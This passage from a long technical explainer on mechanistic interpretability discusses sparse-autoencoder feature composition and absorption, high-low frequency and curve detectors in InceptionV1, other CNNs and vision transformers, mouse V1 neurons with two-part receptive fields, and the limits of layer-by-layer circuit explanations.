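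DUNE's lead depends partly on the measure. When three vision-language models judged the images instead, DUNE came second to semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, essentially the technique that Schubert and colleagues had applied to the weights of the high-low frequency detectors. Here the factorisation reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

DUNE also works on one neuron at a time. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, so splitting each unit would produce several partial car detectors. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept. A dictionary can combine these partial detectors into one direction, but this introduces some error. Circuit-based splitting therefore seems better suited to features that share a neuron by chance, and dictionaries to features in superposition.

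### Wholes and parts

A dictionary can also create a combination that the network never computed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine directions, one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one.

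If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, representing a blue square with both adds $1+1=2$ to the sparsity penalty. A single direction for the blue square adds only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and reproduces the activation equally well. The penalty therefore favours storing the combination when the dictionary has enough room. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this problem feature composition.

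Composed features are difficult to identify when their parts often occur together. The weights of the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a show that they combine fine and coarse inputs. But a dictionary for an earlier layer could also contain a "fine beside coarse" direction just because the two patterns often co-occur, so finding that direction would not show that the earlier layer had already combined them.

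One way to check whether a layer has computed a combination is to compare the direction for the whole with the directions for its parts. If a layer only represents blue and square separately, its activation for a blue square is just the sum of those two directions. A layer that has computed the combination should add a component that isn't in that sum.

Leask and colleagues did something similar for GPT-2, a language model. They trained a second autoencoder to rewrite a dictionary's 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time.

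However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The rest could be information specific to the whole feature, or detail that the second dictionary was too small to capture. The experiment shows that many features in large dictionaries have recognisable parts, but not that they consist entirely of those parts.

Leask and colleagues also moved directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, which showed that they contained information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the dictionary already had. The team concluded that the features are not a canonical set, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

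*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on data built from two pairs of features, with exactly one feature from each pair present in every example. The autoencoders mostly learned combinations of features instead of the four original ones. A commenter objected that the combinations were the natural description, because the activations in the first dataset lay exactly along the directions of those combinations, and the author who replied agreed. If two features always appear together in fixed proportions, the activations alone can't show that they are separate parts.

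### General features with gaps

The sparsity penalty causes a related problem when one feature is a special case of another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature appeared only when the first did. The autoencoder's version of the first feature stopped responding whenever the second was present, and its direction for the second now contained both.

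In their example, the general feature was present in 25% of cases, including the 5% that also had the specific one. With a correct dictionary, the average penalty from these two features is

$$0.20\times1+0.05\times2=0.30$$

If the specific feature absorbs the general one, the average penalty is

$$0.20\times1+0.05\times\sqrt2\approx0.27$$

The copy is equally accurate in both cases, so training prefers the version with the gap.

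The same thing happens in real language models. One feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead, and removing that part of its direction removed its effect on the model's spelling. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries, but note that these tests covered only the first letters of words. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that training can settle into such solutions even when researchers set it up carefully.

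Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found separate features for upper-case and lower-case L. Splitting is usually less of a problem because each specific feature is still easy to recognise, and it may even help. Barez and colleagues describe a "bank" feature that might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still appears to have the same meaning and fails only in certain cases.

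Most of this evidence comes from language models, but the argument about the penalty also applies to vision. Every fur boundary is a boundary, so the two features that Gorton found in unit 376 form this kind of hierarchy. At the edge of a furry animal, the general boundary feature might not activate because the fur-specific feature already represents both the boundary and the fur. Someone tracing circuits from the general feature would then wrongly conclude that it doesn't help to detect animals. A simple test would be to show the network fur boundaries and smooth boundaries at the same angle, but Gorton's paper doesn't report one.

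### Whether larger dictionaries agree

More recent evidence suggests that dictionaries are less arbitrary than these problems imply. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that represent the meaning of texts. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger one. General features that disappeared in larger dictionaries sometimes returned in still larger ones, alongside their special cases. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

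Their theory explains why a dictionary might learn separate features for parts rather than one for the whole. In the blue-square example, both parts always have the same strength. If blue instead has a strength of 1 and square 0.5, a single direction that combines them equally leaves a squared error of 0.125. Separate directions for blue and square can describe every ratio exactly, while a single direction can describe only one. Peng and colleagues show that when features vary freely, any smaller dictionary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. The result also requires the features to be sparse and their directions to be reasonably distinct.

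These conditions seem plausible for early vision, where the strength of a colour and the sharpness of a texture can vary separately. But about 30% of the features did not persist even in these text models, and the result depends on choosing a suitable sparsity level. For InceptionV1, Gorton varied the sparsity penalty for only a few curve features. Training dictionaries of widely different sizes on mixed3b would show whether its curve and boundary features persist, and whether general features that disappear come back.

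## The same detectors in other networks and in animal brains

Nearly all the detectors described so far come from InceptionV1, so they could be quirks of one network. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the value of studying circuits depends partly on universality, their claim that similar features and circuits appear across networks. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each network from scratch and would do better to concentrate on a few important ones.

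### Other convolutional networks

Researchers have found high-low frequency detectors in at least five other networks. Olah and colleagues show examples from VGG19, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* covers the others. In the table, depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Two-factor wiring shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Yes |
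| AlexNet | Second convolutional layer | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not given | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | No |
| VGG19 | Not given | Not given | No |

The examples from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 are single units, not combinations of units fitted to resemble the originals. Each of these networks has its own family of detectors, whose members together cover all directions.

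The wiring is better evidence that different networks share high-low frequency detectors than the resemblance between pictures of them. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, factorising the detectors' input weights gave one group of inputs for fine detail and one for coarse detail, with layouts that are nearly mirror images. AlexNet's detectors take their input from first-layer filters, while InceptionV1's take theirs from more complicated texture units in the third layer. Finding the same arrangement with different inputs suggests that it is useful and not an accident of one training run.

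The similar depths mean less than they seem to, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights and moving its detectors by one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points.

The networks might also share these detectors because they learned from similar photographs, many of which have blurred backgrounds. A little evidence against this comes from a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, in which the team found candidate detectors for three directions. The team expected the detectors to form with most practical datasets, though perhaps not with every artificial one. Entezari and Bair, working separately and with different methods, found blur-contrast units in AlexNet, which adds independent support.

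In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features in several networks and did not know whether these were typical. They also explained that matching units by their activity is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs. To test universality convincingly, researchers would need to describe several features carefully, find them in many models, and then check that the same weights connect them.

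Nobody seems to have run a systematic test of this kind for high-low frequency detectors yet. Researchers could show images with two frequencies to every unit in a large set of networks, including untrained ones, and count how many units respond as expected. Harris and colleagues ran a comparable test for colour opponency in their 2,490 networks but did not examine the weights.

### Curves and lines in vision transformers

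All the networks in the table are convolutional, so they tend by design to treat each part of an image alike. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between tokens. Each layer adds its results to a running total for every token, called the residual stream.

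*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examines three vision transformers. One was trained on labelled images, CLIP on images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. The team trained k-sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons at every layer.

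The early features include colours, lines, curves and textures, and later ones respond to objects and their parts, roughly the same order as in convolutional networks. But many early features depend on where a pattern falls in the grid of patches. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner that fits inside a patch, but not to the same corner split between patches. By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1's first layer would respond in much the same way if its pattern were shifted.

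To find out how these features are connected, the team built a residual replacement model. It describes the transformer as a graph, in which each feature is linked to features in the next layer. An extra node in each layer stands for whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The importance of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

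Here $m$ is the output to be explained and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose an image raises a line feature's activation from its median of 0.1 to 0.8. If each unit of line activation adds 0.5 to a curve feature, and each unit of curve activation adds 2 to the output, the importance of the link between the line and curve features is 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7.

The method starts at the last layer and keeps the most important features. It then moves back one layer at a time, keeping the features with the strongest links to those already chosen. The output $m$ can be the score for a class such as "Granny Smith" or the activation of a single feature, which lets researchers trace how the model detects something simpler.

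The circuit for a feature that responds to the upper half of a curve looks much like the curve circuits in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features contribute to line detectors, which contribute to a simple curve detector, and the line and simple curve detectors together contribute to the final feature. DINOv2 and CLIP have similar curve circuits. Since the three models were trained differently and none is convolutional, this is some of the best evidence that building curves from lines is a general solution.

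This evidence is weaker than the evidence from InceptionV1's weights, which show both which lines contribute to a curve and where each line has to be. To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over all the patches in the image, so the resulting graph leaves out the lines' positions. The method also works from gradients and skips over attention, so it does not explain how the tokens exchange information. The team measured how well its circuits reproduced class predictions but did not report a separate score for the curve circuits.

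Transformers also have features with no obvious counterpart among InceptionV1's early units. Some respond to a fixed position in the image, such as one row or column of patches, whatever the image shows there. The model receives information about each patch's position along with its content, and these features pass the position information to later layers. In one circuit, several position features combine with other features to detect the left side of an object.

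The study mentions neither centre-surround nor high-low frequency detectors, but it reports colour contrasts and low-frequency textures, which are possible ingredients for both. This omission is weak evidence that the detectors are absent, because the team labelled only 200 features per layer and sorted them into broad categories such as "colour", "line" and "texture". A feature that responds to fine texture beside coarse texture could easily have been labelled "texture". Searching for the detectors with the two-sided images that worked for InceptionV1 would be more informative.

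### Simple and complex cells

Brains are a harder test of universality because they do not learn from ImageNet labels. Some parallels involve two types of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual cortex of cats in 1962. Simple cells respond to stripes at a particular angle and position. Complex cells also respond to stripes at a particular angle, but they keep responding as the stripes shift sideways.

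The usual models of these cells use Gabor filters. Let $\varphi$ be how far the stripes have shifted from the best position, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. An idealised simple cell computes $\max(0,\cos\varphi)$, so its response falls from 1 to 0 after a quarter of a cycle. A complex cell combines two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, much like the hand-built edge measure described earlier:

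$$\sqrt{\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi}=1$$

A complex cell responds equally to an edge at its preferred angle wherever the edge falls within the cell's receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells get this tolerance by pooling simple cells that prefer the same angle. The complex Gabors in InceptionV1's conv2d1 layer pool simpler Gabor filters in a similar way, which can be seen directly in the network's weights. In animals, researchers have struggled to measure both the responses and the connections of the same cells, so most of the evidence for pooling has been correlational.

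### Searching for what excites a mouse neuron

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in mice that have something in common with both types of cell and also resemble high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is more interesting because the team searched for whatever varied images would excite each neuron and did not set out to find neurons of this kind.

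Awake mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1. The team then trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. Each network has three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each neuron. It also accounts for eye movements, pupil size and running.

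A neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict it exactly. The team therefore divided the correlation between predicted and actual responses by the highest correlation this variation allows. For example, a model that reaches a correlation of 0.57 when the limit is 0.8 scores 0.71. The median score across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice was also 0.71.

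With a good model, researchers can try far more images than a mouse could ever view. The team first used feature visualisation to find the single image that most excites each model neuron. It then generated 20 varied exciting images, which should differ from one another as much as possible while still exciting the neuron. The method builds on Cadena's diverse feature visualisations and minimises

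$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\Big)-\lambda\min_{i,j}d(I_i,I_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the best single image, and $d$ is the distance between two images. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response is below 85% of $r_{\text{best}}$. The second favours sets whose two most similar images are far apart.

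The 20 images are nearly identical for a simulated simple cell, while for a simulated complex cell they show the same stripes at different shifts. The team used these two cases to define a diversity index, which is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. Most mouse neurons fell in between, with no clear division into types.

A model can be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on, so the team showed the images to the same neurons in later sessions. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best single image, close to the 85% the model predicted. In a separate test, the team used control images that were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any of the varied ones. Images changed in random directions produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore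 tolerate particular changes rather than any small change.

This step has no equivalent in the work on InceptionV1, where researchers can run the network itself and don't need a model of it.

### A field in two parts

For many neurons, the varied images changed in one part of the neuron's field and stayed almost the same in the rest. The changing part looked like different pieces cut from a single texture. To test this description, the team built new images from the formula

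$$I=m_V\,T+m_F\,I_{\text{best}}$$

The mask $m_V$ selects the variable part, which contains a random crop of an optimised texture $T$. The mask $m_F$ selects the fixed part, which is copied from the best single image. If the variable part covers the whole field, the formula describes a neuron that responds to any crop of its texture, much as a complex cell responds to any shift of its stripes.

When the team showed both kinds of image to the mice, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture produced only 31%. This is good evidence for the division, because the difference was measured in the real neurons and the two descriptions predict clearly different responses.

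The team also blanked each part of the best image separately. Blanking the fixed part reduced the response to 74% of that to the full image, and blanking the variable part reduced it to 33%, so the variable part seems to provide most of the excitation. Replacing the fixed part of a two-part image with pieces of random photographs lowered the response to 55% of that to the intact two-part images. Because 55% is lower than 74%, the wrong pattern may be worse than a blank area, as it would be if some patterns inhibit the neuron. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two percentages have different baselines.

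The team tested several other explanations. Letting both parts vary produced images that excited the neurons less and looked less like the originals, so the fixed part needs a particular pattern. Mixing a fixed pattern and a texture over the whole field also worked less well. Electrode recordings gave similar results to microscope recordings, and so did models trained only on periods when the eyes moved little.

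The fixed and variable parts of a neuron's field also do not seem to correspond to its centre and surround. The team mapped the classical centre of each field by flashing small light and dark dots, and neither part consistently matched it. The surround, the area around the centre that modifies the neuron's response, also extends far beyond the region covered by the images.

Most of the playback tests used neurons that the model predicted would tolerate a lot of variation, although a test of randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. Images that strongly excite these neurons are also rare. Among 41 million crops from natural photographs, only 0.006% reached 85% of the best response in the model. The two-part description applies to each neuron's strongest responses and may be less informative about the moderate responses that make up most of what a mouse's brain receives.

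### Fine texture and object boundaries

In about 76% of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer patterns than the fixed part, and in about 5% it preferred coarser ones. Mice have poor eyesight, so even the fine patterns were coarse by human standards. In the tests with stripes, they repeated every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, where a fist held at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.

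To test whether this preference could help detect objects, the team used photographs of birds in which people had marked each bird's outline. It searched more than a million crops for the 100 that most excited each model neuron. The division between bird and background in these crops matched the division between the two parts better than in random crops for 51% of neurons, and worse for 5%.

The team then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, so that only the frequency and angle of the stripes marked the outline. The preferred image of 99.1% of the neurons contained a boundary. This is less striking given that three quarters of the images came from sets with different stripes on the bird and the background. But most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single set of stripes, so the choice of images alone does not guarantee the result. The stripes on either side of the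 boundary differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in angle for 22%, and in both for 38%.

The team tested frequency and boundaries only in the model. The playback experiments make the model more credible, but the team did not show the striped birds to mice. The effects on natural images were also modest, and frequency alone explains little of how these neurons respond. When the team varied the content of one part at a time, the typical correlation between frequency and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

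### How close the parallel is

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part fields closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors in image networks. Both compare fine detail on one side with a coarser pattern on the other, and both seem useful for finding boundaries that aren't marked by a difference in brightness. The team suggests that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding them.

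The main difference is that InceptionV1's LF-factor responds to many coarse patterns, while the mouse neurons respond to one particular coarse pattern in one particular place. We can compare the idealised high-low detector described earlier with a made-up mouse neuron that computes $\max(0,E+F)$. $E$ is 1 if there is fine texture in the variable part and 0 otherwise. $F$ ranges from 1, if the fixed part contains the preferred pattern, to −1, if it contains the opposite one.

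| Image | High-low detector | Made-up mouse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture beside the preferred coarse pattern | 6 | 2 |
| Same, with the fine texture shifted | 6 | 2 |
| Same, with the coarse pattern shifted by half a cycle | 6 | 0 |
| Fine texture everywhere | 0 | 1 |

The two columns use unrelated scales, so only the pattern within each column matters. By this description, the mouse neuron is like a complex cell on one side and a simple cell on the other. A closer match to the network's detectors would tolerate shifts on both sides, but that version worked less well in mice.

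The two also differ in how common they are. High-low frequency detectors are a small equivariant family within mixed3a. In mice, most neurons tend to prefer finer patterns in the variable part, and the study does not show that they form a family of rotated copies.

The main result in the mouse is unlikely to be an artifact of using a convolutional network as the model. The team trained the model to predict neurons' responses, not to name objects, and the real neurons responded to the two-part images. The frequency and boundary tests are more open to this concern, although simulated simple and complex cells put through the same procedure did not show the same preferences.

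In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature that researchers then found in biology, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. The mouse study comes close to this and makes universality more plausible. But it doesn't cleanly confirm a prediction, because it found a related feature rather than the same one, and the researchers drew the parallel after seeing their results.

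### What the mouse wiring shows

The evidence for high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 comes largely from the network's weights. Ding and colleagues looked for something comparable in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with an electron microscopy map of their connections. The mouse had watched videos, so the team used a model of its responses to predict how its neurons would respond to photographs. They then trained a second model on these predictions and used it to generate varied images.

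In a check on three other mice, the diversity index from the indirect model had a correlation of 0.46 with the index from a model trained directly on photographs, so the measurements for individual neurons are fairly noisy.

Connected neurons had somewhat more similar preferred images than unconnected neurons whose fibres passed within 5 micrometres of each other. The analysis covers 19 neurons that send signals and 570 that receive them, with 706 connected pairs and 18,162 unconnected pairs.

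If tolerance builds up as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, the receiving neuron in a connected pair should have a higher diversity index than the sending neuron. It did, by an average of 0.16. But the difference was 0.14 in unconnected pairs, so the connection doesn't explain most of it. The 19 sending neurons had lower indices than their neighbours in general. The remaining 0.02 is barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). Sending neurons with a lower index also formed more connections for the same amount of contact between fibres, but this correlation comes from the same 19 neurons.

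The team describes this as the first evidence for such a hierarchy between individual neurons in the same layer of the cortex. Even if later data confirm it, the result concerns tolerance in general and does not show that some inputs carry fine texture and others a coarse pattern, or that the two arrive from opposite sides of the field. Nothing in the mouse data yet corresponds to the HF-factor and the LF-factor. The team expects more complete maps to let researchers study how several inputs jointly produce a two-part field.

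### Colour and suppression in animal brains

The parallel is looser for colour. Franke, Cai and colleagues recorded 3,331 neurons in the V1 of three mice for *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* (2024). Mice have two types of cone, one sensitive to ultraviolet and the other to green. The researchers flickered both colours independently in a central spot and in a ring around it. About a third of the neurons were colour-opponent in the centre, meaning that an increase in one colour and a decrease in the other excited them. The surround responded mainly to brightness.

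The mouse neurons compare colours within the centre, while InceptionV1's colour centre-surround units seem to compare the centre with its surroundings, so the two are not the same detector. Colour opponency was much weaker in the centres of the retinal cells that send signals to the brain, so Franke and colleagues conclude that later stages probably compute it by combining centre and surround signals. InceptionV1 similarly builds its centre-surround units a few layers after the input. The journal judged the data solid but the evidence for some conclusions incomplete.

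Colour-opponent neurons were most common in the part of mouse V1 that covers the upper visual field, where a mouse sees the sky. One type, excited by green and inhibited by ultraviolet, occurred almost only there, and the researchers suggest that it helps mice notice dark predators overhead. A convolutional network cannot specialise like this because it applies the same weights at every position. Universality may therefore hold better for features useful everywhere in an image than for those that suit one animal's surroundings.

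Many neurons in macaque V1 and in V4, a later visual area, fire at a moderate rate even when the animal looks at a grey screen. For each of these neurons, one consistent kind of image raises this rate and another lowers it. The suppressing images differ from the exciting ones in features such as angle, texture or colour, so the inhibition is more specific than a general damping of activity. This resembles the negative weights in InceptionV1, where curve detectors inhibit detectors for the opposite curve. But a macaque neuron can signal suppression by firing below its moderate starting rate, whereas the ReLU hides how strongly an InceptionV1 unit was inhibited.

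## Testing whether understood parts explain the whole network

Curve and high-low frequency detectors recur across several networks, but this doesn't show how much of any one network they explain. *Curve Detectors* describes the hope that researchers could eventually reverse engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits. It adds that not every neuron is meaningful, so explaining a whole network this way would also require accounting for what the understood parts leave out.

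### The layer-by-layer argument

In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. Nobody can follow such a program until they work out what the variables stand for, such as "curve" or "dog". Reverse engineering a network therefore means correctly understanding every neuron and then the weights that connect them.

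Applied to the whole network, the argument goes like this:

1. People can understand the first layer directly, because its weights apply to pixels.
2. Each later unit takes a weighted sum of the units before it and applies a ReLU. Someone who understands the earlier units and the weights therefore understands the later unit.
3. Repeating step 2 up to the last layer explains the whole network.

This argument is a form of proof by induction, and it would be conclusive if step 2 held exactly. In practice, step 2 holds approximately. How closely it holds depends on how clean the parts are, whether people know the rule for combining them, and how much remains unexplained.

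The combination rule is the easiest of these to supply, since the formula for a unit is known exactly. But a person can't follow a sum of several thousand terms, so researchers look at the largest weights or skip the nonlinear steps, and end up understanding a simplified version of the rule.

Clean parts are harder to find. A weight on a polysemantic unit could represent any of several connections, and a sparse autoencoder can't always distinguish a whole from its parts. Even the curve detectors may not be natural units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features at angles between those of the known neurons, and Fel and colleagues argue that the neurons and the new features are all fragments of one continuous feature. They also explain why the responses of some curve units repeat after half a turn instead of a full one. These units seem to respond to a component of the continuous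 feature that repeats twice per turn. An account of each neuron's wiring could therefore be correct even if the list of neurons divides the feature arbitrarily.

Olah also raised the possibility that some features stay hidden because they are only small parts of many neurons. A survey of individual neurons would never find them.

The Circuits group estimated that it had covered 80% of the neurons in early vision, but this estimate doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour those neurons explain.

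### How the unexplained parts add up

If researchers can explain a share $r$ of what each layer does, and the rest is lost at every layer, they can explain a share $r^L$ after $L$ layers.

| Share explained per layer | After 5 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An account that explains 90% of each layer would explain only about an eighth of a 20-layer network, which is about as deep as InceptionV1. To explain 90% of the whole network, it would need to explain 99.5% of each layer. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured $r$ for InceptionV1 and it would surely differ between layers.

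Simple multiplication sometimes underestimates how well an explanation works. The idealised high-low frequency detector had a total input of 8 and a bias of −2 for its preferred image, giving an activation of 6. If an explanation captures only 90% of the input, it predicts 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, which is low but still clearly active. For an image with a total input of 1.5, both the real unit and the explanation give 0, so the ReLU removes the error. Errors from different units can also cancel, and a network with several ways of recognising a dog may not need all of them.

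In other cases the estimate is too optimistic. With a total input of 2.2, the same detector has an activation of 0.2, but the explanation predicts 1.98 − 2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The explanation therefore misses the whole response, even though it accounts for nine tenths of the input. Later layers are also less well understood than early ones, so a constant 90% is too high. An average over many photographs can also hide a gap that affects every image of one rare class.

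*Causal scrubbing* describes a way to test an interpretation by replacing the activations that the interpretation treats as unimportant with activations from other inputs. It handles polysemantic neurons by rewriting each one as a sum of clean components plus an error term, which it leaves unexplained. This works if the error is unstructured. But if other units compensate for the error, the explanation has to include them, or it will predict worse performance than the network has.

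Researchers can stop errors from compounding by giving each layer's explanation the network's real activations as input. Each of the 20 steps could then be 90% accurate. But this tests the steps only one at a time, and the argument depends on them working in sequence.

### A curve circuit written by hand

The best evidence that a chain of steps can work comes from the curve detectors. Olah describes a "clean room" reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, in which a small Python program sets all the weights. "Clean room" is a software engineering term for rebuilding something from a description of what it does, without copying the original.

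The program follows the wiring described earlier, from edge filters to lines and small curves and then to larger curves. It repeats each pattern of weights for every angle, so a short program can set around 50,000 weights. Such a short summary is possible only because the network's own weights have the same kind of regularity.

*Curve Circuits* compares the handwritten detectors with the originals by showing both artificial curves. The handwritten ones "approximate the natural ones" across a range of sizes and angles. Olah and colleagues similarly write that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Neither description is quantitative. The handwritten detectors also handle variations in colour and texture less well than the originals do, and these variations matter in photographs but not in simple drawings of curves.

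A stricter test is to put the copies into InceptionV1 in place of the original curve detectors and measure how much accuracy they restore. If $A$ is the network's accuracy, the share restored is

$$\frac{A_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{removed}}}$$

For example, if accuracy is 70% for the full network, 66% without the curve detectors and 69% with the copies, the copies restore three quarters of the lost accuracy. A result like this would be more informative than a comparison on artificial curves, because later layers might depend on responses to texture or colour that such curves never produce.

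The handwritten circuit is good evidence that circuit explanations are more than stories about pictures of weights, because someone who had misread the weights would be unlikely to build a working detector from that reading. It shows that the described method is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only this method, because different wiring can produce similar responses, as it did in the two versions of the centre-surround unit. The circuit also explains only a small part of the network, since the ten curve detectors are about 2% of the units in mixed3b.

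Researchers can also test a circuit by damaging it. According to Olah, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the explanation of the dog-head pathways, which are deeper in the network than the curve detectors. The evidence would be stronger with error rates for animals facing left, since removing an important unit could make the network worse at classifying both.

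### Small weights and the skipped ReLU

Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors as built mainly from detectors for smaller curves and lines, but acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

Whether the small weights matter depends on how their contributions combine. A unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights. Suppose 50 of them have a size of 0.5, the other 6,350 have a size of 0.02, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 25 if they are all positive. If the small ones have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 1.6. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 127, about five times as much as the large ones. Real weights will be somewhere in between, and in any one image most inputs are inactive. A diagram of the largest weights can't show how much the small ones cancel.

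*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the group's survey of early vision, gives readers access to the weights behind its diagrams so they can check for cherry-picking. Access doesn't explain the small weights, though, and a better test is to remove them and see what changes. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates this test with a method designed with the InceptionV1 circuits in mind. The method cuts connections while trying to preserve a chosen feature's response, and measures how much of the response survives at each level of sparsity. Researchers can use these measurements to test claims about which connections matter most.

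A separate problem is that expanded weights skip the ReLU between two layers. If an earlier unit raises an in-between unit's value from −3 to −1 before the ReLU, the ReLU still outputs 0, so the change has no effect on later layers, whatever the expanded weight is. An expanded weight is therefore best read as a connection that exists in some images.

Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating effects for particular images, but they then lose the main attraction of reading weights, which is that one diagram describes the unit's behaviour for every image. The handwritten curve circuit runs with its ReLUs in place, so its success doesn't depend on the linear approximation.

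### Labels based on correlation

The argument also assumes that each unit is named correctly, and many names are based on which photographs activate the unit. A whisker detector, for example, could be mislabelled as a cat detector. If 100 of 1,000 photographs contain cats, and the unit is active for 80 of those and for 10 others, then 89% of the photographs that activate it show a cat. Later units might also use its signal to recognise otters or seals, and those connections would baffle someone who relied on the label.

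Olah discusses unit 409 in mixed4b. The photographs that activate it show dogs' heads, so it could be a whole-head detector, a snout detector with a large field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which favours a whole-head detector. Editing photographs would be a more direct test. If the unit detects whole heads, moving the eyes below the snout should reduce its response, even though every part is still there.

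Researchers can catch some labelling mistakes by examining the circuits. If a supposed cat detector gets nearly all its excitation from units that detect thin, curved lines, its label is probably wrong. But this check relies on the labels of the earlier units, so a mistake in one layer can carry over to the next.

Olah and colleagues cite more basic doubts, from work suggesting that image networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice, and that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones. They reply that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons convinced them that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction, is understandable. This evidence comes from experience more than from a controlled test, and mostly from one network. Olah mentions in his talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn meaningful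 features.

### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Most circuit diagrams label units with feature visualisations, so a misleading image of one unit can spoil the explanation of every unit connected to it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the standard visualisation methods each have a built-in bias. Optimised images can activate a feature very strongly without resembling anything in a real photograph. Searching a finite collection of photographs produces natural-looking images, but may find only weak or unstable examples.

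The second problem comes from using a cutoff. If the number of photographs halves with each extra unit of activation, then half of all the photographs above any cutoff are within one unit of it. The examples are mostly ones that barely qualified, and a slightly higher cutoff would replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving every image a weight that rises smoothly with the feature's activation:

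$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

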